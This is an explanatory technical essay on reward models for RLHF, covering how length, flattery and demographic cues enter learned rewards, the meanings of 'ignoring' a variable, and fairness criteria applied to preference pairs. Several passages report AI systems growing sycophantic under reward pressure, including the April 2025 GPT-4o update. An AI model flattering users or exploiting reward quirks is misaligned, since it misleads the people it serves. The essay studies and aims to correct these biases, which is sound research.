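# Making a learned evaluator depend on some variables and ignore others: fairness constraints, invariance and mutual information applied to reward models

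## What does it mean for an evaluator to use a variable or ignore it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, with higher numbers for better responses. Developers train it on human or AI judgements, then use its scores to train the language model that people talk to. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models are the main kind of learned evaluator, a class that also includes language models that compare two answers and pick one.

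A model trained on an evaluator's scores learns to produce whatever scores well, so it matters what the scores depend on. A developer would like them to depend on whether the answer is correct, addresses the prompt and is supported by the evidence, but not on its length, on flattery, or on whether the user is a man or a woman. Researchers in fairness and causal inference have developed tools for stating and enforcing such requirements. But "ignores length" can mean at least four different things, and an evaluator can satisfy one of them while failing another.

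### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The training data for a reward model consist of preference pairs: a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label saying which response a person or an AI system preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, connects such labels to scores. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as eʳ turns this, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows, into

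P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Training looks for the function r that makes the observed labels as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising, on average over the pairs,

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where y⁺ is the response that the labeller chose and y⁻ the one that the labeller rejected. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. A lead of one point for the chosen response brings the loss down to 0.31, and a deficit of one point raises it to 1.31. The function r is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top, which converts the model's internal state at the last token into a single number.

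The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding ten points to the score of every response to that prompt doesn't change it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to an added constant, which can differ between prompts.

The model that learns from the scores is the policy. Developers give it prompts, have it write responses, score these, and update it so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point π₀. The exact solution is

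π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ),

so training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and a small β means strong pressure. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive what this does to any attribute of the responses: the attribute becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance, among the starting model's responses, with that exponential factor.

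### How length and flattery get in

The loss depends only on how the chosen response scores relative to the rejected one, so a reward model can lower it by using any attribute that helps tell the two apart, even one unrelated to truth or usefulness. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset that isolates this effect for flattery. Each prompt contains a question and the user's tentative answer. The words "Yes, you are right." open the chosen response 80% of the time and the rejected one the other 20%. Suppose a reward model gave w points for that phrase and nothing for anything else. Its average loss would be smallest where σ(w) = 0.8, or w = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The loss there is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores both responses equally.

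Ordinary preference data contain milder imbalances. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two responses used list formatting, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one attribute at a time and asked both people and evaluators to choose between versions. The evaluators chose the exaggerated version over the plain one in 60.1% of cases. Across five attributes (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), the exaggerated attribute had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, which suggests that the model had turned a slight imbalance in the data into a strong preference.

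To study flattery, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. When the highest-scoring of N responses was selected, agreement became more frequent on those prompts as N grew, and less frequent on the others.

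The same thing happened in a product when OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

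### Four meanings of "ignores"

In the simplest sense, an evaluator uses a variable if its input includes that variable, and ignores it otherwise. An evaluator without access to a user's profile cannot get the user's sex from the profile, but it may still infer it from a name or remark in the prompt. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which builds rewards from the items of a written rubric, says only that leaving information out of the rubric reduces the reward model's capacity to learn a bias from it, not that it removes that capacity. An evaluator can hardly ignore length in this sense, because any evaluator that receives the text also receives its length. Being an input is also a weak sense of "use", because an input may have no effect on the score.

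Ignoring a variable can also mean that the model's internal representation, the vectors of numbers it computes on the way from text to score, does not contain the variable. This is the case if no classifier trained on those vectors, known as a probe, can predict the variable better than chance. If a probe succeeds, the representation contains the variable, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that a representation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

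*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model can contain two variables about equally and depend on just one. A probe could tell from the vectors of the language model BERT whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common answer. When the researchers erased that information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words stayed at 94%. Erasing fine-grained part of speech, which a probe could read about equally well (89.5%), cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 12%, while erasing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, but that is enough to support the conclusion.

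A third meaning is statistical. An evaluator ignores length if its scores have the same distribution for long and short responses, and uses length if the distributions differ. In practice people often compare only the averages. Fairness research has three standard versions of this criterion, called independence, separation and sufficiency. All three describe a population of responses and don't directly describe how the evaluator computes a score. If the negative reviews in a test set have more typos than the positive ones, a gap in average reward between the two groups will partly reflect the typos. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) note in *RATE* that such a gap can be large even for a reward model that is completely insensitive to the attribute, and suggest that much of the reported length bias may be an artefact of this kind.

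Under the fourth meaning, counterfactual invariance, changing the variable alone leaves the score unchanged. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines X(z) as the input as it would have been had the attribute taken the value z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to the attribute if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, except in cases of probability zero. Wang and colleagues apply this definition to reward models by treating the prompt and response together as X. An evaluator uses the attribute in this sense if some change to the attribute alone changes the score. This is probably what most people mean when they complain that a reward model is biased towards length.

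Counterfactual invariance is only as precise as the list of what must stay fixed when the variable changes. One can add a compliment to an answer and leave the rest as it was, but a 100-word response has no obvious 50-word version that is otherwise identical. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason why counterfactual examples are hard to obtain. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) address the problem for school mathematics by holding correctness fixed. They had a language model lengthen correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477 while keeping them correct, and they count any resulting change in how the reward model ranks correct against incorrect answers as length bias. Someone who wanted to hold the density of information fixed would build different pairs and test a different requirement.

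Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that counterfactual invariance implies certain statistical independences, but that no set of independences implies invariance or even bounds how often the output would stay the same if the variable changed. In one of their examples, z is 0 or 1, u is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is 1 when z and u differ and 0 when they agree. The output is 1 half the time whatever z is, so it is independent of z, yet changing z while u stays fixed always changes the output.

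Suppose a representation stores only the output in the example. No probe could recover z from it, yet the score could still change with every change to z. The example therefore also counts against a common assumption, held by Elazar and colleagues, that a model cannot be using information if a probe for it does no better than chance.

### Long answers that are usually good

A small example shows the difference between the statistical and the counterfactual meaning. Each response has quality q, either good (1) or bad (0), and length l, either long (1) or short (0). Half of all responses are good, half are long, and q equals l in 80% of responses. Lengthening a response does not change its quality. Here are three possible rewards.

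| Response | Share | r = q | r = q − 0.6l | r = 1 if q = l, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, long | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Bad, long | 10% | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Good, short | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad, short | 40% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average, long** | | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Average, short** | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Effect of lengthening alone** | | 0 | −0.6 | +1 if good, −1 if bad |

The reward r = q, where q is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, does not depend on length, so changing only a response's length leaves its score the same. Long responses still average 0.8 and short ones 0.2, because four fifths of the long responses are good and only one fifth of the short ones are. The reward r = q − 0.6l, where l is 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one, subtracts 0.6 from the score of every long response, yet both groups average 0.2. An auditor who compared averages would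 pass the reward that penalizes length and fail the one that ignores it. Equal averages are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a reward to ignore length.

An auditor who compared whole score distributions instead of averages would detect the length dependence in r = q − 0.6l, whose scores are 0.4 or −0.6 for long responses and 1 or 0 for short ones. The same test would miss the problem with the reward in the last column, which is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 for both long and short responses. That reward is statistically independent of length, yet changing only the length switches every response's score between 0 and 1, and among short responses the bad ones score higher.

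Suppose a policy starts out writing responses in the proportions of the table and is then trained on each reward. Under r = q, strong optimisation leaves only good responses, 80% of which are long. The share of long responses rises from 50% to 80% even though the reward does not depend on length, so longer responses after training are not proof that the reward model favours length. Under r = q − 0.6l, strong optimisation leaves only good short responses. With β = 0.1, training on this reward multiplies the odds of a short response over a long one of equal quality by e⁶, or about 400.

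The average gap can even have the wrong sign. For a reward of the form q − cl, the gap between long and short responses is 0.6 − c, so with any penalty c between 0 and 0.6, long responses score higher on average even though the reward penalises length. Something similar seems to occur in real reward models. Fein and colleagues found that several recent models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward verbosity, now penalise it. These models rank a correct solution above an incorrect one less reliably when the correct one is wordy. Yet for one of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, rewards on a general benchmark still have a positive rank correlation with length (0.267). The two results come from different data, so the parallel is loose, but a developer who looked only at the correlation might well correct for length in the wrong direction.

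With more than one prompt, the training data also don't determine how much the reward is shifted up or down for all responses to each prompt. If prompts with a high shift also tend to get long answers, the shifts will raise the average reward of long answers. Lamparth and colleagues point out that such shifts change a regression measure of how much a reward relies on a feature, but don't change the optimal policy. Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids this problem.

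It remains to ask which reward the Bradley–Terry loss would favour in this little world. Take pairs of one good and one bad response, drawn independently, and labellers who always choose the good one, so that length never sways a label. Suppose the reward model cannot observe quality directly and has only a cue c that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to length. Working out the odds for each kind of pair gives the reward that minimises the loss:

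r = 4.39c + 2.77l,

where the coefficients are 2 ln 9 and 2 ln 4. Length gets a large weight without any bias on the labellers' part, because it helps to fill in what the cue misses. It raises the share of correctly ranked pairs from 90% to about 95%. More data of the same kind would only estimate the coefficient more precisely, which bears out the remark by Wang and colleagues that a larger dataset does not cure a spurious correlation. Worse, a reward model that ignored length would lose those five points of accuracy on any test set from the same source, so the usual benchmark would count the repair as damage.

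### "Ignore" is an equality, "use" is not

To ignore length in the counterfactual sense, an evaluator must give an answer the same score whatever its length. A developer can impose this requirement without deciding whether long answers are better or worse than short ones, and has no numerical value to set.

The negation of the equation is of little use because it requires only that some change in the variable change the score. The reward r = −q meets this requirement, since it depends on quality as strongly as r = q does. The reward r = 0.001q also meets it. A sensible requirement that an evaluator use quality has to specify which way the score should move and by how much.

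An evaluator can use a variable in the wrong direction even when the intended direction is written down. *From Constitutions to Control* fits a rubric-based reward to preferences from a model guided by Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how its models should behave. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted coefficient on sycophancy was positive. The paper's remedy is to require coefficients of zero or more for desirable behaviours and zero or less for undesirable ones. This doesn't set the size of the coefficients, so a desirable behaviour can still have a coefficient of zero and no effect on the reward.

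The size of an attribute's effect on the reward matters as well as its sign, because one attribute can outweigh another. The reward 0.5q − 0.6l increases with quality but still scores a bad short response (0) above a good long one (−0.1). To rank every good response above every bad one, the weight on quality must be larger in absolute value than the weight on length. The overall scale of the reward also matters. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying the reward by a constant is equivalent to dividing β by it, so two reward models that rank every pair identically can produce different policies. The right size for an effect is sometimes an empirical question. For list formatting, Bharadwaj and colleagues compare how often evaluators and people choose lists, rather than requiring evaluators to be indifferent. Evaluators and people disagreed less on this attribute than on any other in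 the study, in about 15% of cases for reward models.

The direction in which a variable should affect the score sometimes depends on another variable. Fein and colleagues propose that each answer should score at least as high as the next in this order: direct correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong, direct wrong. Hedging should therefore lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. All five reward models they tested scored the direct version of a wrong answer above the hedged version. But because the order allows ties, an evaluator that ignored hedging and scored only correctness would also satisfy it. Requiring hedging to affect the score means replacing each "at least" with a margin and choosing its size.

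## Which fairness criteria can be applied to a reward model?

Fairness researchers call leaving a variable out of a model's input "unawareness", as when a lender deletes sex from loan applications. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach ineffective because of redundant encodings, which are other features that a model can use to predict the missing variable. None of these features needs to be a strong clue by itself. If three cues each match a person's sex 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of the three is right 90% of the time, and a vote of nine such cues is right 98% of the time.

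Text contains many cues to attributes such as race. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Mire and colleagues that reward models penalise African American Language. A reward model that isn't given a writer's race can therefore still treat Black and white writers differently, and a developer can't withhold dialect because it is part of the text the model scores.

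Unawareness can also make predictions worse. Suppose 90% of women and 50% of men prefer the first of two answers, and equal numbers of women and men give labels. A reward model that cannot tell the sexes apart does best by scoring the first answer 0.85 points higher. This predicts a 70% preference for everyone, which is too low for women and too high for men.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

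The standard fairness criteria restrict how the score R, the true label Y and the attribute A vary together, but they don't restrict the input. Anyone who has these three values for enough items can check the criteria without knowing how the model works.

Independence, written R ⊥ A, requires the score to have the same distribution at every value of the attribute. It is also called demographic parity or statistical parity, and *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) cites papers on it from 2009 onwards. Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections from Dwork and colleagues. The first is that a bank can satisfy independence by accepting qualified applicants from one group and the same proportion of unqualified applicants from another. The second is that independence rules out even a perfect predictor if the label is correlated with the attribute.

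Separation requires that, among items with the same label, the score has the same distribution for every value of the attribute (R ⊥ A | Y). Hardt and colleagues introduced it under the name equalized odds. For yes-or-no decisions, it means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. If a numerical score satisfies separation, so does every decision made by comparing the score with a fixed threshold. A perfect predictor always satisfies separation. Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which applies only to items whose true label is favourable, such as people who would repay a loan.

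Sufficiency requires that, among items with the same score, the label does not depend on the attribute (Y ⊥ A | R). A score that is calibrated within each group satisfies this, because in every group 70% of the items scored 0.7 have a positive label, and likewise for other scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan showed in 2016 that calibration within groups generally conflicts with equalized odds.

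When quality q is the label and length l is the attribute, the results for the three earlier example rewards differ from one criterion to the next. In those examples, a response's length matches its quality 80% of the time.

| Reward | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = q | fails | holds | holds |
| r = q − 0.6l | fails | fails | holds |
| r = 1 if q = l, otherwise 0 | holds | fails | fails |

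The reward q − 0.6l satisfies sufficiency even though it takes 0.6 points off every long response. Each of its four possible scores (1, 0.4, 0 and −0.6) corresponds to only one combination of quality and length, so the score determines the quality exactly and knowing the length adds no information about it. Sufficiency therefore allows an evaluator to penalise an attribute such as length, as long as a given score implies the same thing about quality whether the response is long or short.

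### Raw rewards from different prompts

These definitions assume that each item has its own score and label. In preference data, each label belongs to a pair of responses, and comparisons determine the scores only up to an additive constant for each prompt. These constants don't affect the optimal policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such constants.

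Requiring equal average reward across groups of prompts therefore constrains something the data don't determine. Suppose a reward model gives an average of 2 points to responses to economics prompts and 5 points to responses to physics prompts. Subtracting 3 points from the reward of every response to a physics prompt makes the averages equal, but the new reward is equivalent to the old one.

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, nevertheless define group fairness for reward models as equal average reward across groups of prompts. They chose this definition because most bias tests swap a word such as "he" for "she" in a fixed prompt, whereas real groups of users ask different questions and seldom state who they are. To get texts of comparable quality from different groups, they took 2,000 papers from each of eight academic fields, which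 stand in for occupational groups. They used "Write an abstract for a paper with title…" as the prompt and the published abstract as the response.

None of the eight reward models tested gave every field the same average score. The F-statistic, which compares variation between fields with variation within them and is near 1 when the fields don't differ, ranged from 70 to 518. In every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different averages. But subtracting each field's average from its own scores would bring every F-statistic to zero without changing what a policy would ideally learn from the model, so the F-statistics are not evidence that economists would get worse answers than physicists.

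The paper's other measure, the largest gap between two fields' average rewards divided by the model's mean reward, is even more fragile. If field averages run from 2 to 3 and the overall mean is 2.5, the measure is 40%. Adding 10 points to every score reduces it to 8%. One model in the benchmark has a value of −112%, presumably because its mean reward is negative. Song and colleagues conclude from this measure that better reward models are fairer, since the two top-ranked models on a public leaderboard had the smallest values, 12% and 10%. But one of those two, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, had the second-highest F-statistic of the eight models.

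The gaps are not random, though. The pattern of averages across fields in Nemotron had a correlation above 0.8 with the pattern in five of the other seven models. Song and colleagues suspect similar training data and methods. The gaps would also matter to a developer who compared scores across prompts, for instance by keeping only training examples that score above 3, because fields with low averages would then supply fewer examples. To test what a policy would learn, one could instead pair each real abstract with a deliberately damaged version and ask whether the reward model picks the real one equally often in every field. (A separate proposal by Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, uses "fairness" in another sense, treating reward as a resource and training the model to spread the margins between chosen and rejected responses more evenly.)

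Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) at Meta separated the harmless part of such a gap from the harmful part in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a man or a woman, or a white or a Black person, in cases where the difference should not affect the answer. They sampled responses to both versions, kept those with no gendered or racial wording, and scored each one under both prompts with a public Skywork reward model. The same response scored about 0.24 points higher when the prompt described a white person rather than a Black person, and about 0.24 points higher when it described a man rather than a woman.

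That constant has no effect in GRPO, a common training method that compares each response only with others to the same prompt. Responses also scored higher under the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for sex. This bonus does affect GRPO, because it favours some responses to a prompt over others, and a policy can get it by answering men and women differently. Demir and colleagues compare a policy's answers for the two groups by scoring both sets under the same prompt, after swapping the pronouns and other gendered words, so that any constant cancels.

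### The criteria for pairs

The remedy is to apply the criteria to the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Let D = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) be this difference, and let Y be 1 if the labeller preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(D) is the predicted probability that Y is 1. The criteria's requirements then depend on the order in which the dataset stores the two responses, and on whether the attribute belongs to the prompt or person, and so is the same for both responses, or to an individual response, as length does. The results in the next four paragraphs are derived from the definitions, except where a paper is named.

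Many datasets store the preferred response first, so Y is 1 for every pair. Separation compares groups among pairs with the same label, so it becomes identical to independence when every pair has the same label. Sufficiency holds for any reward model, because the label never varies. Randomly choosing which response comes first in each pair restores both labels and makes the criteria distinct again.

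When response pairs are in random order, independence from an attribute of the person, such as sex, is a weak constraint. A lead for the first response is as common as an equal lead for the second, so the average of σ(D) is 0.5 for both men and women whatever the model does. Independence therefore constrains only the size of the leads, and a reward model that was always right for men and always wrong for women, by the same margins, would satisfy it. Separation requires the margin between the preferred and the rejected response to have the same distribution for both sexes, which implies that the model agrees with labellers equally often in both groups. Independence imposes the same requirement when the preferred response always comes first, so one formula can express either criterion depending on how the pairs are ordered.

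Sufficiency requires a lead of a given size to correspond to the same probability of preference in both groups. If labellers agree with a one-point lead 73% of the time for men, they must also do so for women. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training already pushes towards this. If the model is flexible enough to reach the minimum of the loss, and labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule, σ(D) equals the true probability of preference given the input. The reward model is then calibrated in every group that the input identifies. It may be miscalibrated in groups that the input doesn't identify, as in the example where women and men preferred different answers.

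In all these statements, Y is the labeller's choice, not the true quality of the response. A reward model that perfectly reproduced a prejudiced labeller's choices would satisfy both separation and sufficiency with respect to those choices.

Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues had already published pairwise criteria for search results and recommendations in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (2019). One, within-group equal accuracy, is close to separation for an attribute of the prompt. It would require a music service to rank jazz songs against each other as accurately as it ranks country songs against each other. The paper also points out that equal opportunity and equalized odds are the same for pairs, because swapping the two items turns a true positive into a true negative, so equalising one rate equalises the other.

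### Attributes of one response

When the attribute belongs to the response, the two responses in a pair can differ in it. Narasimhan and colleagues give the example of ranking restaurants for students who want cheap food. Their version of independence, pairwise statistical parity, requires a French restaurant to rank above a Mexican one as often as the reverse. Their pairwise equal opportunity requires a cheap French restaurant to rank above an expensive Mexican one as often as a cheap Mexican restaurant ranks above an expensive French one. For a continuous attribute such as length, the corresponding criterion requires the model to be equally accurate whether the better response is longer or shorter.

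The earlier example, in which the reward model's cue c for quality is right 90% of the time, shows how far these requirements can differ. The table compares the reward that minimised the loss in that example, 4.39c + 2.77l, with a reward that uses only c. It covers pairs of one long and one short response, and counts a tie as half.

| | r = 4.39c + 2.77l | r = 4.39c |
|---|---|---|
| Long response ranked first | 94% | 85% |
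| Correct when the long response is better | 99% | 90% |
| Correct when the short response is better | 81% | 90% |
| Size of lead means the same whichever response leads | yes | no |

Independence would require 50% in the top row, and neither reward comes near it, since the long response is better in 94% of these pairs. The reward that uses length fails separation because it is 18 percentage points less accurate when the short response is better. Dropping length satisfies separation but violates sufficiency. When the cue-only reward scores one response 4.39 points higher, that response is better 99.9% of the time if it is the long one, but 84% of the time if it is the short one. Of the three criteria, separation comes closest to what people mean by length bias, because an evaluator violates it by marking down good short answers but not by preferring long answers when they are better.

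Kumar and colleagues measured something like the criteria in the first three rows for sex and race. They trained reward models on several datasets, including one of posts and replies from Reddit's legal advice forum, where users' votes show which of two replies people preferred. They then put a short sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of the replies. When two replies were identical except for that sentence, a model based on Llama 2 7B scored the woman's version higher about 90% of the time, whereas a model that ignored the sentences should average 50%.

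Kumar and colleagues also tested pairs of replies that differed in quality, beginning one with "I am a woman." and the other with "I am a man." The model's accuracy, normally 79%, rose by 5.8 points when the better reply began "I am a woman." and fell by 9.2 points when they swapped the sentences. Separation requires these two accuracies to be equal, but they differed by 15 points. Real replies seldom begin this way, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, so the figures show how sensitive the model is to such a statement but don't estimate the harm in ordinary use.

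### Training a reward model under a fairness constraint

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, build fairness criteria into reward model training. Their method, FARO, uses preference pairs that come with a sensitive attribute S and a permitted attribute U. For a tutoring system, S could be a student's sex and U their age, because the system may reasonably adapt its advice to age but not to sex. Training can use S to check the constraint even if the reward model scores only the text, so FARO goes further than unawareness even when S is withheld from the model.

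FARO minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss subject to a limit on how much a chosen quantity q may differ between groups:

minimise loss(r) subject to |qᵢ − qⱼ| ≤ τ for all groups i and j.

Choi and colleagues turn this into a single objective with a Lagrangian, a standard device that adds to the loss each violation of the constraint multiplied by a penalty weight λ:

min over r, max over λ ≥ 0, of loss(r) + λ · violation(r).

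Training alternates between adjusting the reward model to lower the total and updating λ, which is raised for constraints the model still violates and lowered for those it satisfies. To limit the number of constraints, the method compares each group with one reference group instead of with every other group. If two groups are each within τ of the reference, they are within 2τ of each other.

The quantity q has to change smoothly with the model's parameters, which rules out the share of correctly ranked pairs. A small change in the scores usually leaves every ranking as it was, so FARO instead uses p, the probability that the model gives to the response people preferred. The gap in p between groups is not always an upper bound on the gap in correct rankings, although the paper describes it as one. Suppose p is 0.6 for every pair in one group, while in another it is 0.9 for half the pairs and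 0.3 for the rest. Both groups average 0.6, yet the model ranks all the pairs correctly in the first group and only half in the second.

The paper defines q in three ways. For demographic parity, q is the average of p within each group. For equalized odds, it is the average of p within each group, calculated separately for Y = 1 and Y = 0. For counterfactual fairness, it is the average of p among people who share both S and U. All three names come from the fairness literature, but the paper's definitions differ from the original ones.

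FARO stores the preferred response first, so p already measures the model's agreement with the labeller. If the average of p is the same in every group, the model agrees with labellers to the same degree in every group. By the derivation above, this is an averaged form of separation. The paper's "demographic parity" is therefore closer to Hardt and colleagues' equalized odds.

For equalized odds, FARO defines Y as 1 when the reward model ranks the pair correctly, because the human label is constant in this format. The constraint equalises the model's average confidence across groups, separately for the pairs it gets right and the pairs it gets wrong. It does not equalise the share of pairs the model gets right. Suppose the model is right on 95% of men's pairs and 55% of women's, and that in both groups p averages 0.8 when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. The model satisfies the constraint,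 yet its error rate is nine times as high for women. Conditioning on the human label in randomly ordered pairs would avoid this, and would give the constraint that the paper calls demographic parity.

The third constraint compares different people who have the same permitted attribute, for instance men and women of the same age. Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues defined it in 2017, compares a person with the same person had their sex been different. In the form that Demir and colleagues give,

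P(Ŷₐ = o | Z = z, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = o | Z = z, A = a),

where Ŷₐ is the prediction had the attribute been a, o is any outcome, and Z is the observed context. Both sides condition on the same actual attribute a, and only the hypothetical one changes. FARO never changes anyone's attribute, even hypothetically. Its constraint is parity within levels of U, and since no set of statistical independences implies counterfactual invariance, as Fawkes and Evans proved, satisfying it does not show that the score would stay the same if the person's sex were different.

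### What the FARO experiments found

Choi and colleagues first tried the method on US census data, predicting employment. The constraint reduced the gap in demographic parity from 0.037 to 0.007, while an alternative that adjusts the decisions after training reduced it to 0.026. Accuracy was 0.877 without the constraint and 0.889 with it. For equalized odds, the gap fell from 0.112 to 0.073, but this result is much less certain because the baseline varied by ±0.132.

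For language models, they trained reward models on PRISM, a preference dataset that records the social background of its raters. They then tested the reward models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, taking the option with the highest reward as the answer. The ambiguous questions in BBQ don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". A bias score above zero on these questions means that wrong answers match the stereotype more often than they contradict it.

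| Bias on ambiguous questions | Original model | "Demographic parity" | "Equalized odds" | "Counterfactual fairness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, with little loss of accuracy. On ambiguous questions, Gemma's accuracy went from 63.9% to between 62.9% and 63.7%, and Phi's rose by two to four points. The constraint called equalized odds reduced bias least in all three models. This is to be expected, since it doesn't limit differences in error rates, but results from three small models are weak evidence.

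It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the constraints, because the comparison lacks a reward model trained on PRISM in the same way but without a constraint. The baseline is instead the original language model, and Choi and colleagues took Gemma's baseline score from elsewhere. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the PRISM data or from picking answers by reward. The constraints also relate only indirectly to BBQ, because they apply to groups of raters, while BBQ tests for stereotypes about people described in its questions. A reward model could agree equally well with male and female raters and still rely on a stereotype that both groups share.

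The second test used HolisticBias, a collection of prompts that mention many kinds of identity. For each prompt, the researchers generated ten responses, used the reward model to pick one, and had a separate classifier rate its toxicity. They divided this toxicity by the toxicity of responses taken directly from the language model, so a lower ratio is better. For Gemma the ratio was 0.71 for the baseline, 0.46 under the parity constraint, 0.36 under the counterfactual one and 0.19 under equalized odds. For Phi and Qwen no constraint lowered the ratio by more than about 0.08. Equalized odds, the weakest constraint on BBQ, did best here for both Gemma and Phi. But toxicity does not measure any of the three criteria. A reward model can steer a policy away from offensive text about everyone and still rank answers less accurately for one group than for another. The paper also argues that fairness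 passes from the reward to the policy, but neither benchmark measures how well the reward model ranks answers for each group.

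## How does the origin of the labels decide which criterion to impose?

A developer can rarely check counterfactual invariance directly, because very few responses exist in two versions that differ only in length. But the developer can measure how scores, labels and attributes vary together in a dataset, so Veitch and colleagues worked out which statistical criterion a counterfactually invariant predictor has to satisfy. It has to satisfy independence for some datasets and separation for others, depending on whether the text caused the label or the label caused the text, and on how the attribute came to be correlated with the label.

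### Dividing the input by cause and effect

In this argument, the input has three parts. The attribute does not affect the first, the second does not affect the label, and the third is the rest, which depends on the attribute and affects the label. For example, the input might be a product review, the label whether other customers vote it helpful, and the attribute the reviewer's sentiment. Facts about how a shoe fits belong to the first part because they are the same whether the reviewer loved or hated it. A word like "great" depends on sentiment but may not affect helpfulness, in which case it belongs to the second. An enthusiastic reviewer may also write in more detail, which readers find helpful, and that detail belongs to the third.

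A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it uses only the part of the text that the attribute does not affect. If that part is statistically independent of the attribute, so is the score of every invariant predictor. This reasoning does not require anyone to find the parts in an actual text.

In the helpfulness example, the text causes the label, since customers vote after reading. Veitch and colleagues call this the causal direction. They call a film review with a star rating anti-causal, because the reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the text.

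The attribute and the label can be correlated even if neither causes the other. One reason is confounding, where both share a cause. People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also be more generous with helpful votes, so cheerful reviews get more votes. The other reason is selection, where the attribute and the label both influence which examples enter the dataset. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror films will have higher ratings than romantic comedies in the dataset, even if they don't among films in general.

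The theorem has three cases:

| How the data arose | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The label caused the text | Separation |
| The text caused the label, without selection (confounding is allowed) | Independence |
| The text caused the label, with selection but no confounding, and the correlation is "purely spurious" | Separation |

A correlation between an attribute and the label is purely spurious if, given the attribute and the part of the text it does not affect, the rest of the text provides no further information about the label.

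With confounding alone, the facts about a shoe's fit remain unrelated to sentiment, so the criterion to impose is independence. If selection keeps cheerful reviews only when they are helpful, the cheerful reviews in the dataset will contain better facts than the gloomy ones. But this selection depends on the facts only through the helpfulness label, so facts and sentiment remain unrelated among reviews with the same label, and the criterion to impose is separation.

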